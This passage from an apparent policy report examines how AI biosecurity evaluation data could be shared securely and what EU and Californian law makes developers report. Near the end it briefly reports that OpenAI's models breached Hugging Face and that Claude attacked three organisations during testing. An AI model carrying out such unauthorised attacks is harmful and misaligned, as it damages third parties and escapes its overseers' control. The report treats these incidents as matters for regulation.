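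Registration, blinding and public code could not have caught the coding problem. They protect against analysts who choose a convenient method or favour one group, and there is no sign that anyone at Active Site did either. The definition of "correct" seemed reasonable but turned out to be too generous. Rerunning the analysis would have reproduced the same 56, so someone had to read the notebooks to find the problem.

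### Who can get the records

Hong and colleagues' data availability statement links to the statistical analysis plan and an appendix to the preregistration. A separate statement links to the public code for the analysis and the random assignment, with instructions for reproducing the results. The code needs the participants' results to run, but Hong and colleagues do not say whether these are included.

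The paper also does not say who may apply for the conversations, notebooks or activity logs, whom to ask, what conditions applicants would have to accept or how long Active Site will keep the files. The omission is noticeable in a paper that is otherwise so open, and METR itself argues that policymakers can interpret trials like this only if the methods are transparent.

SecureBio and RAND evidently did get access to the files. Hong and colleagues thank staff at both organisations for helping with the trial. They name two of the reanalysis's four authors, thanking Jon Sanders for that help and Nelly Mak for comments on the draft. Their familiarity with the trial probably made the reanalysis better, and they still published a finding that complicates the original conclusions. But there is no published way for a critic with no connection to Active Site to get the same files.

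Some of these files shouldn't go online, since the participants talked to models whose safety classifiers were off, and monitoring software recorded what they did on their computers for eight weeks. An anonymous file with one row per participant would let others check the statistics, but it would not have exposed the mistake about the DNA, because the mistake was already in the coding.

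## How hazardous evaluation data could be deposited and shared securely

Active Site shouldn't simply post its participants' conversations with the models online, but if the files stay with its team, only people the team knows can check the work. Virologists have a similar problem with data on dangerous viruses, and a group of biosecurity, law and statistics researchers has written a detailed plan for sharing that data.

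### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from training on the data. Each level generally keeps the protections of the level below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Check on the user | Examples of added protection |
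|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of who used what, limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that trace a leaked copy |
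| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of the particular use | A trusted research environment, decoy data that reveal an intruder |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance | Facial recognition |

A trusted research environment is a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse data they cannot copy out.

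The scheme is aimed at specialised models trained on DNA or proteins, and some evidence suggests that withholding data from them works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and it did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained it further on human viruses, and it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Anyone with the right data could do the same to a model they have downloaded, so Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data too.

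Under their plan, a new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals are a response to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Its committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and refused applicants have little or no way to appeal.

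The rules would cover only new data, but would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They would need official backing. Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the plan, asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House's science office formalise a framework for controlling biological data.

Classifying data this early also reduces reliance on reviewing papers just before publication. Such review has sometimes worked. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) gives an example from 2014, when journal editors and authors consulted the American government and removed information from two papers about a new botulinum toxin. But only a minority of life science journals had written policies on such risks when *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* appeared in 2021, and scientists can avoid journals by posting papers online themselves.

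The main objection to the levels is that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that researchers can't identify in advance which data points would give a model a harmful ability, so they would have to withhold very large amounts, including useful data, which would probably hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels rest on the untested assumption that experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour are especially important. Several models already predict well from genetic sequences alone. If that proves generally true, the levels will need revising.

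Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that a committee would have had to lift them for COVID-19 before it knew how serious the outbreak was. In January 2020, nobody knew that COVID-19 would become a pandemic. Within weeks, scientists were producing data that might belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4, and vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

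### What carries over to evaluation records

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the levels for training data and do not discuss records of AI evaluations. The levels would work badly for such records. A transcript in which a model corrects a novice's attempts to grow a virus contains no new sequences or measurements, so it would probably count as BDL-0 and have no restrictions. It could be more useful to an attacker than a file of protein structures.

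The National Academies' objection is also much weaker for evaluation records. Harmful training data is hard to separate from harmless data because nobody knows which details a model relies on. Evaluation records are easier to divide, because a statistician can calculate a confidence interval from the grades without seeing the questions.

The procedure for sharing virus data suits AI evaluations better than its categories do. An AI company could sort its records by hazard before a test begins, and outsiders who request access could be guaranteed a decision by a deadline and a right of appeal. It is even more important than with virus data that whoever decides on access is independent, because a virologist usually gets credit when other people use their data, while an AI company may be embarrassed if an outsider finds that a reassuring result was wrong.

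### The layers of an evaluation's records

| Layer | What an outsider could check | Main risk | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each question and run | Averages, margins of error, selected runs, the effect of related questions | Small, if the question numbers are arbitrary | Open |
| Outcome for each participant | Success rates, dropouts, significance tests | Someone could identify a participant | Open if it has almost no personal details, otherwise controlled |
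| Scoring rubrics | Whether the scoring was sensible and another rule would change the result | A rubric for a weapons task contains much of the answer | Secure environment |
| Questions and answers | Whether the test measures what the company claims, and whether the answers are right | Hazardous facts, and leakage into training data | One redacted example in public, the rest in a secure environment |
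| Transcripts and notebooks | Whether the graders were right, how hard the testers tried, why people failed | Working instructions, private remarks, ways around safeguards | Secure environment |

For a harmless test, a company could publish everything except the private remarks and perhaps the questions. The table assumes a test about weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't mention most of these layers. A company that treats them as a single file has a reason to withhold the grades along with the transcripts. Researchers increasingly put code, data and laboratory methods in separate repositories instead of one supplement to a paper. Smith and Sandbrink see this as a way around the problem, because each part can then have its own access rules.

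### Recomputing a score without seeing a question

Suppose a company gives a model six secret questions, two about each of three laboratory protocols, and runs the test four times. It publishes this table, in which 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
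| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Run 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |

The model got 14 of 24 answers right, or 58%. It got five of the six questions (83%) right at least once, and two (33%) right every time. The company could accurately publish any of these figures, and a reader with the table can see which one it chose.

A reader can also correct the margin of error. If the answers fall into $k$ groups of equal size, with an average score of $\bar p_j$ in group $j$ and $\bar p$ overall, the approximate 95% interval is

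$$\bar p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\bar p_j-\bar p)^2}$$

Treating all 24 answers as independent gives a margin of 20 points. But the four attempts at each question are not independent, and grouping the answers by question raises the margin to 33 points. Grouping them by protocol raises it to 50, which would take the interval past 100%, so three protocols are too few to support any conclusion. Readers can calculate all of these margins without knowing what protocol B is about.

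The model got question B1 wrong every time. The question may be hard, or the answer key may be wrong, and only someone who can read the question could find out which. Readers also can't tell from a table of grades whether a grader was too generous.

If the company keeps each question's arbitrary number the same when it tests later models, readers can compare two models question by question. Renumbering the questions at random each time would hide the topics equally well but make this comparison impossible.

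### Open deposit, as METR does it

METR already publishes detailed results for one of its main measurements, the time horizon. This is how long a task would take a human expert if METR predicts that a model will succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code. The tests cover more than a hundred software tasks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per model per task.

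In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled about every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced that the public repository had data for both sets, so sceptics can look for the tasks that caused the difference. Outsiders have also used the data in their own work, such as *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a personal project that uses METR's run-by-run file to estimate separate horizons for different kinds of work.

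METR has itself run into the problem of missing data when it uses other organisations' benchmarks. To estimate a time horizon, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the time horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls. With scores for each task, METR can estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. As METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, this is impossible with only an overall percentage, and most public benchmark scores are overall percentages. In those cases METR assumes that $\beta$ is about 0.6, the average on its own tasks.

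The assumption can hide large differences in how often a model completes long tasks. If half of a benchmark's tasks take 15 minutes and half take four hours, a model with a one-hour horizon will score 50% overall whatever $\beta$ is. It will complete 77% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones if $\beta$ is 0.6, but 98% and 2% if $\beta$ is 2. For a dangerous capability, a model that sometimes completes the long tasks is much more worrying than one that almost never does.

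METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so it had less reason for secrecy than a company testing for biological weapons. But a file of grades recorded as ones and zeros looks much the same whatever the questions were about. Companies also wouldn't need to build a new archive for such files. Every Eval Ever, the shared repository that supplies results to the system Reuel and colleagues built, accepts grades for individual questions as well as averages and can convert the output of several popular testing programs.

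### Controlled access through an independent panel

More sensitive files need someone to decide who may use them. Yale University's YODA Project and the nonprofit platform Vivli have such arrangements for clinical-trial data. Smith and Sandbrink give another example, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from British family doctors. It screens applicants and reviews their research plans, requiring a trustworthy funder, a sound method and a benefit to the public.

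A similar process could work for the records of an uplift trial. The team would deposit its files with an archive and publish a description of what they contain, how long the archive will keep them and how to apply for access. Harvard's Dataverse already lets researchers restrict files while keeping the description public and searchable. An applicant would explain who they are, who is paying them, what they want to check and which files they need.

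The panel would then decide by a fixed date whether the applicant is trustworthy and whether the work requires the hazardous files. It would not consider whether the findings might embarrass the company. It could publish a list of requests and refusals, so that outsiders would notice if it kept refusing critics.

The National Academies compare two ways American health research has tried to vet people. For the NIH's main database of genetic studies, a committee reviews every request, even when the same scientist has applied before. All the committee's members were federal employees, and many researchers disliked having no say. The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from volunteers, mostly vets the person. A researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility for them, and the researcher takes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. They can then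 start new projects without making another request, though they must publish a description of each one.

The All of Us approach seems better suited to AI because companies release new models often. A statistician the panel had already approved could examine the records for a new model the week it came out. It would be safer to also review each project that uses transcripts that might contain working instructions.

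Technology companies have also let outsiders apply to use their data. The *Data Access Application Guide* from SOMAR, a social-media archive, directs researchers to apply to SOMAR for data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They can work with the data only inside SOMAR's secure system. For a different Meta dataset, researchers apply through Meta's website and choose between Meta's secure system and SOMAR's. A critic of an AI company would probably prefer the first arrangement, since it doesn't require working on the company's computers.

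### Analysis inside a secure environment

In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is stored. They log in with at least two forms of identification to a system cut off from the internet, where they can install only approved software. A reviewer checks their results before anything leaves the system. OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study English patients' health records, works in broadly this way.

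Some environments go further and don't let researchers see the data at all. The researcher writes a program, the environment runs it, and the researcher receives the results after they have been checked. Smith and Sandbrink call this "code only access". They also suggest sharing simulated data, which the researcher could use to test the program. Code only access would be enough to recalculate the results of Active Site's trial, but not to repeat the reanalysis, which depended on reading the notebooks.

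Suppose an independent researcher wanted to extend the reanalysis to the participants who had only the internet. They would read those participants' notebooks inside the environment and record whether each person chose the right DNA and a workable method. They would then ask to take out a table of perhaps four numbers. The reviewer would check that the table contained no DNA sequences or laboratory instructions and that nobody could identify a participant from it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose adding the check for sequences and instructions to the privacy checks that health databases already make.

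If the company employs the reviewer, they could block an awkward finding by calling it hazardous. The reviewer should therefore be able to block findings only for safety or privacy reasons, and the researcher should be able to appeal to someone else. If an appeal fails, the archive could still announce that it has withheld a result.

Some environments keep a public log of every analysis that anyone runs on the real data, which helps readers check a company's critics as well as the company. If an outsider ran 50 analyses and published the only one that made the company look bad, the log would show the other 49. This is the same kind of selection that companies make when they report their best run.

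Many of the protections in the BDL plan would be excessive for evaluation records. For example, identifying users by how they type takes months of observation, but a statistician might need access for only a week. Usage logs, hardware keys and daily limits on how many transcripts each user can open are cheaper and would probably prevent more harm.

### Fixing a secret plan with a hash

A company that keeps a test plan completely secret until the test is over can still use a cryptographic hash to prove that it fixed the plan in advance. Smith and Sandbrink suggest publishing a hash, which they call a checksum, when researchers can't share their data at all.

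A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. If you add a full stop, it begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

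A company could use it like this:

1. On March 1 it writes a plan with the questions, the scoring rule and a danger threshold of 60%. It adds a long random number to the file.
2. It calculates the file's hash and posts it on a dated public register.
3. In April it runs the test.
4. In May it gives the file to an inspector, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the company has not changed the plan since March 1.

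The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what the plan says. If the threshold were the only secret in the plan, an outsider could write 101 versions, one for each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, calculate each hash and see which one matched.

The weakness is that the company can prepare several plans. Suppose it posts four hashes on March 1, for plans that differ only in their thresholds of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The model scores 55%. The company shows the inspector the 60% plan, the hash matches, the date is right and the model appears to be safe. The company never mentions the 40% and 50% plans, which would have classed the model as dangerous. The hash proves that the company didn't change the file it showed, but doesn't rule out that it discarded others.

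A company could post hashes of several plans for the same test and later reveal only the plan it likes. A register can prevent much of this by requiring the company's name, one entry per test and a date by which the company must reveal the plan behind every entry. Four entries for the same test would then look suspicious, and the company would have to show all four plans. Inspectors should accept hashes only from the register, because otherwise the company could post them anonymously elsewhere and still choose which one to reveal.

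Hashing the results has the same weakness, because a company could run a test five times, hash each set of results and deposit only the lowest. It can make this harder by linking the runs. If $r_i$ is the record of run $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, each new hash includes the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. If the company posts each hash as soon as the run finishes, it can't later remove run 3, because the hashes for runs 4 and 5 would no longer match. But it could do extra runs on another computer and never add them to the chain. Only someone who can count the runs could catch that, such as a benchmark's owner who hosts the test or an outside evaluator working inside the company. A hash also can't show that the results are true, because the company could hash a made-up file.

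### Leaks and recognisable participants

Once hazardous data reaches the open web, nobody can take it back, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out. An archive can limit the damage by storing the layers separately, so that someone who steals the grades doesn't also get the transcripts. It can also delete hazardous transcripts once nobody is likely to need them. A secure environment stops researchers from copying files but not from remembering a useful paragraph, which is a good reason to vet people who read transcripts more carefully than those who only run code.

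Hidden marks for tracing leaks would be hard to use in evaluation transcripts, because changing the words would alter the evidence that researchers came to check. This is less of a problem in a DNA sequence, where some letters can be changed without changing the protein it encodes, so each user's copy can carry its own pattern.

Removing names doesn't do much to protect participants. If $n$ people are spread evenly over $k$ combinations of personal details, the expected number who are the only person with their combination is

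$$n\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

Suppose a file on 153 people gives their age group, sex and field of study, with 60 possible combinations. About 12 people would have a combination that no one else shared. Adding one more detail with ten possible values, such as university, would raise this to about 119. Someone who knew a participant could probably find their row and see how well they had done at making a virus. A public file should therefore give little more than each person's group, results and whether they dropped out. Researchers who need to know whether biology students did better could look at the full file in the secure environment.

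### Delays, costs and who decides

Slow approval could make the system useless. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. If a panel had taken three months to approve a critic's request for GPT-6 Astra's records, the critic would have received them after GPT-6.2 Astra was released. Panels could approve people before a release. Companies could deposit the grades, which anyone can see without approval, on the day the model comes out.

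Secure environments are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building one that small laboratories can use, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Much of the expense in their plan comes from the computing power needed to train AI models inside the environment. Analysing evaluation records usually takes far less computing power, since a laptop can handle a table of grades. A researcher who wants an AI model to search thousands of transcripts would need more, because the model would have to run inside the environment to keep the transcripts from leaving it.

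Universities that run uplift trials would also have little reason to do the work of depositing their data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) says that promotion committees took years to recognise openly released software and mostly still wouldn't count a release with managed access. The post concerns biological AI tools, but the same would probably be true of a restricted set of transcripts. Archives could help by giving each restricted deposit a permanent public record that other researchers could cite.

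The choice of host affects whether critics trust the system. A company can host its own records cheaply and already has the security, but it would control access to evidence about itself. A government agency has experience with dangerous information, though an all-government committee was unpopular with geneticists. A university archive would be more independent but might not have anyone who can recognise a hazardous protocol. Smith and Sandbrink think a shortage of such experts could hold back any such scheme. A reasonable compromise would be for an archive to host the files while a panel of biosecurity experts and statisticians decides on access. The company could warn the panel about hazards but not veto requests.

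Vetting can also exclude people with good ideas. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their staff before they can use biological AI tools, much as banks check their customers. This is quick and gives the institution a reason to be careful. But some critics of AI companies are bloggers or work for very small organisations, and others work in countries whose universities the panel may not know. They could apply with a sponsor from a recognised institution, or use code-only access, which requires less trust.

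Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers might claim a security risk to avoid showing badly documented or invented data. An AI company with a weak trial could do the same. Before accepting a restricted deposit, the archive should have someone open the files, confirm that they match the public description and check that the published results can be reproduced from them. The company would have to pass these checks even if nobody ever applied to see the data.

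## What European and Californian law makes developers report

The European Union and California both now require some reporting from AI developers, but neither makes them deposit their evaluation data. In Europe, most of the leading companies have agreed to give a regulator detailed results in confidence, and the public may get only a summary. California makes companies publish a summary but requires them to give the state very little further detail about a model they have released.

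### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means a large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. *Article 55* (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. *Annex XI* (same site) lists what they have to document, including their evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results. Under *Article 53* (in the European Commission's online edition of the Act), they have to show this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only if it asks.

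None of these provisions mentions the number of people in a trial, the rubric or individual scores. The separate *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in much more detail what companies should do about safety and security, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

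### What the AI Office receives

A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. This report is separate from the company's published system card and has to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's best performance. It also compares the scores with any human baseline and across different versions and settings.

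The company includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It can't pick five reassuring ones, and it also has to add any transcript that makes a real difference to understanding the risk. But five samples are too few to check the grading. If graders got 10% of the answers wrong, five random samples would miss every error with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

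With 30 samples, the probability falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a test matters to a release decision.

The Code sets a high standard for the tests themselves, which must be reproducible and free of flaws that could undermine the results. Samwald and colleagues suggest ways to show this, such as large enough samples, measures of statistical power, blinded graders and repeated runs. A company could also securely give the AI Office its evaluation data and code. These are only examples, so a company could meet the standard another way and not report a confidence interval.

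Companies also have to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. All three of the 2025 model reports failed a similar STREAM criterion, which requires companies to state which results would have changed their conclusion. The Code focuses more on what might change later, such as new tools that make the model more capable.

A company may redact its report to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim version that justifies the release, which doesn't need to include the test results. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. It also keeps a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for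 at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

### What the public can read in Europe

Companies that follow the Code publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards, and the Code does not require them to mark what they removed.

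Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. This reduces paperwork for small models, but the public can't check the comparison if the developer doesn't publish the scores.

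A researcher can't get the full report just by asking the AI Office, because Article 55 makes the information confidential. The public may learn more from outside evaluators who test the model after its release. Under the Code, a company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### California's public summaries

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest law of its kind in force in the United States. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

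These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

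The developer must publish the summary before or when it releases the model. A six-week delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would now break the law if the law covers the model. Labeling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not help much, since letting outsiders use a model generally counts as releasing it. But SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might argue that an experimental release qualifies.

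A system card can serve as the Californian report. The leading companies were already publishing far more than SB 53 requires, so the law probably changed little for them except the deadline. It makes more difference to a company that would otherwise publish nothing, but it doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. Such a company could write only that it had assessed biological risk with benchmarks and a human trial and found the risk acceptable.

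SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This ban could matter more than the list of required contents. For example, a prosecutor could argue that a company misled the public by presenting the lowest of five scores as the model's result. The company might answer that it honestly distrusted the higher scores.

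Companies may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But a company can avoid these duties by leaving a detail, such as the size of a trial, out of the summary in the first place.

### Models that stay inside the company

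Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

These summaries might not mention an uplift trial, because they cover risks from the company's own use of the model, while the trial measures what a novice could do with it. A company that decides not to release a model after a biology trial with worrying results could therefore have nothing to report to the state about the trial, even if its engineers keep using the model.

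European law is less clear about unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that another article exempts them. On this reading, OpenAI would not have had to report to the AI Office on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved.

A model can count as being on the market without being on sale. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this can happen when a company builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. A company whose staff rely on a powerful unreleased model might therefore have to file a report. The company could argue that the staff are only doing research, and whether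 it must report may depend on what they use the model for.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It is still stricter in some ways, such as giving companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

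In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's reporting duties would end only if the state repealed them, Congress overrode them or a court struck them down. None of these would change American companies' duties to the AI Office for models they sell in Europe.

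### A trial of 20 people under both laws

A hypothetical large developer that has signed the Code recruits 20 novices and asks them to plan the production of a known virus. Ten have the new model with its safeguards removed, and ten have only the internet. Six people with the model write a workable plan, compared with two without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.8 to 11. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

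| | AI Office, under the Code | Public, under the Code | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the trial took place | Yes, if the result is relevant to the risk | Only if the company mentions it | Only if the company mentions it |
| Group sizes | Very probably, in the account of how the company ran the trial | Not required | Not required |
| Rubric | A description of the scoring, and more on request | Not required | Not required |
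| Individual results | At least five random samples, and more on request | Not required | Not required |
| Whether the company fixed its analysis in advance | Not required, but the AI Office could ask | Not required | Not required |

California's government would get no more than the public, because its confidential summaries concern only internal use.

The company could tell the public that "a trial with human participants found no statistically significant uplift". That would be true, since results this uneven would turn up by chance about 17% of the time. But readers would not know that the model had tripled the success rate or that the trial could not rule out an elevenfold increase. The AI Office would probably have enough information to work this out.

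The rule on samples works less well for a trial like this than for a benchmark. Samwald and colleagues describe samples of a model's inputs and outputs, so the company might send five of the model's answers instead of the work of five participants. Even if it sent five participants' plans, any particular plan would have only a 25% chance of being included. If one novice had written an unusually dangerous plan, the AI Office might have to rely on the company to recognise that it was important and include it.

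If the company finishes the trial two months after the release, the result should reach the AI Office in the next update. California requires a new public summary only when the company releases a new or substantially modified model, so the result might never become public there.

### Preregistration, raw data and unpublished tests

Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires companies to preregister tests. The closest equivalent is the safety framework that both call for. Under the Code, a framework normally defines measurable levels of dangerous capability, and the company has to finalise it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. In California, large developers must publish their frameworks, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

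This makes it harder to change a danger threshold secretly. But a framework doesn't usually specify how many people a trial will recruit, how graders will score them or which result will count as the main one. A company could also finish the tests and then revise the framework, as long as it met the deadlines.

Neither set of rules requires developers to deposit their data. The Code's ten-year retention rule covers a detailed description of each evaluation, and California's five-year rule covers only information that developers have redacted. After sending the AI Office its samples, the company in the example could apparently delete the 20 participants' conversations without breaking either rule, unless it had promised to keep them or the AI Office had asked for them.

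The Code and SB 53 differ most on unpublished tests. The Code requires a company to report all relevant results, which would include a worrying trial left out of its system card. But the company decides what is relevant, at least at first. Unlike a drug company, it doesn't have to register a test before starting it, so the AI Office may not know that a result is missing. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments done under the company's own framework. But it protects certain employees who tell the authorities that their company has broken the law, which may be the most likely way for a hidden result to come out.

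### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP. The Commission therefore can't enforce the rules for o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro until then.

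Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. In principle, the AI Office could ask for all 20 participants' scores and have a statistician recompute the result.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information, and it must consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

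California's penalties are much smaller. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

The first European case concerns security failures, not missing data. It came after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only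 that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The case could still affect whether the Commission gets to see the results of tests on unreleased models. The incidents happened during internal testing, so the companies may argue that the research exemption covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission's argument succeeds, it would have a stronger claim to such results. If it fails, a company may be able to keep them to itself until it releases the model.

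### Whether summaries are enough

The best argument for publishing only summaries is that a regulator can still see hazardous details that the public can't. The AI Office can read a transcript from a weapons trial and question the company about it, while an attacker learns only the overall conclusion. The argument is weaker in California, where the state doesn't receive a fuller version than the public does.

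Summaries also take less work to write, and they protect trade secrets such as elicitation techniques. The Code allows smaller companies to give less detail even in their reports to the AI Office. A law that required full data might also not have passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

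Strict reporting could also discourage testing, because staff at a company that has to report every worrying result may avoid experiments that could produce one. The Code partly deals with this by requiring state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but it would be hard to prove that a company had deliberately avoided looking for worrying results.

These arguments don't justify leaving out harmless basic numbers. A company that has signed the Code already has to describe its methods to the AI Office, so adding the group sizes to its public summary would take little work. In SB 53, California's legislators complained that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and called for it to be standardised and objective, but they let each company decide what its summary would contain.

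Confidential reporting also depends heavily on the regulator noticing mistakes. Researchers from two other organisations found the DNA coding mistake in Active Site's trial, whereas the AI Office would have to find a similar error with its own staff and appointed experts. A modest change would require companies to publish, for every evaluation they rely on, the number of people or questions, the results for each group and the confidence interval. The transcripts would stay with the regulator.

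## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

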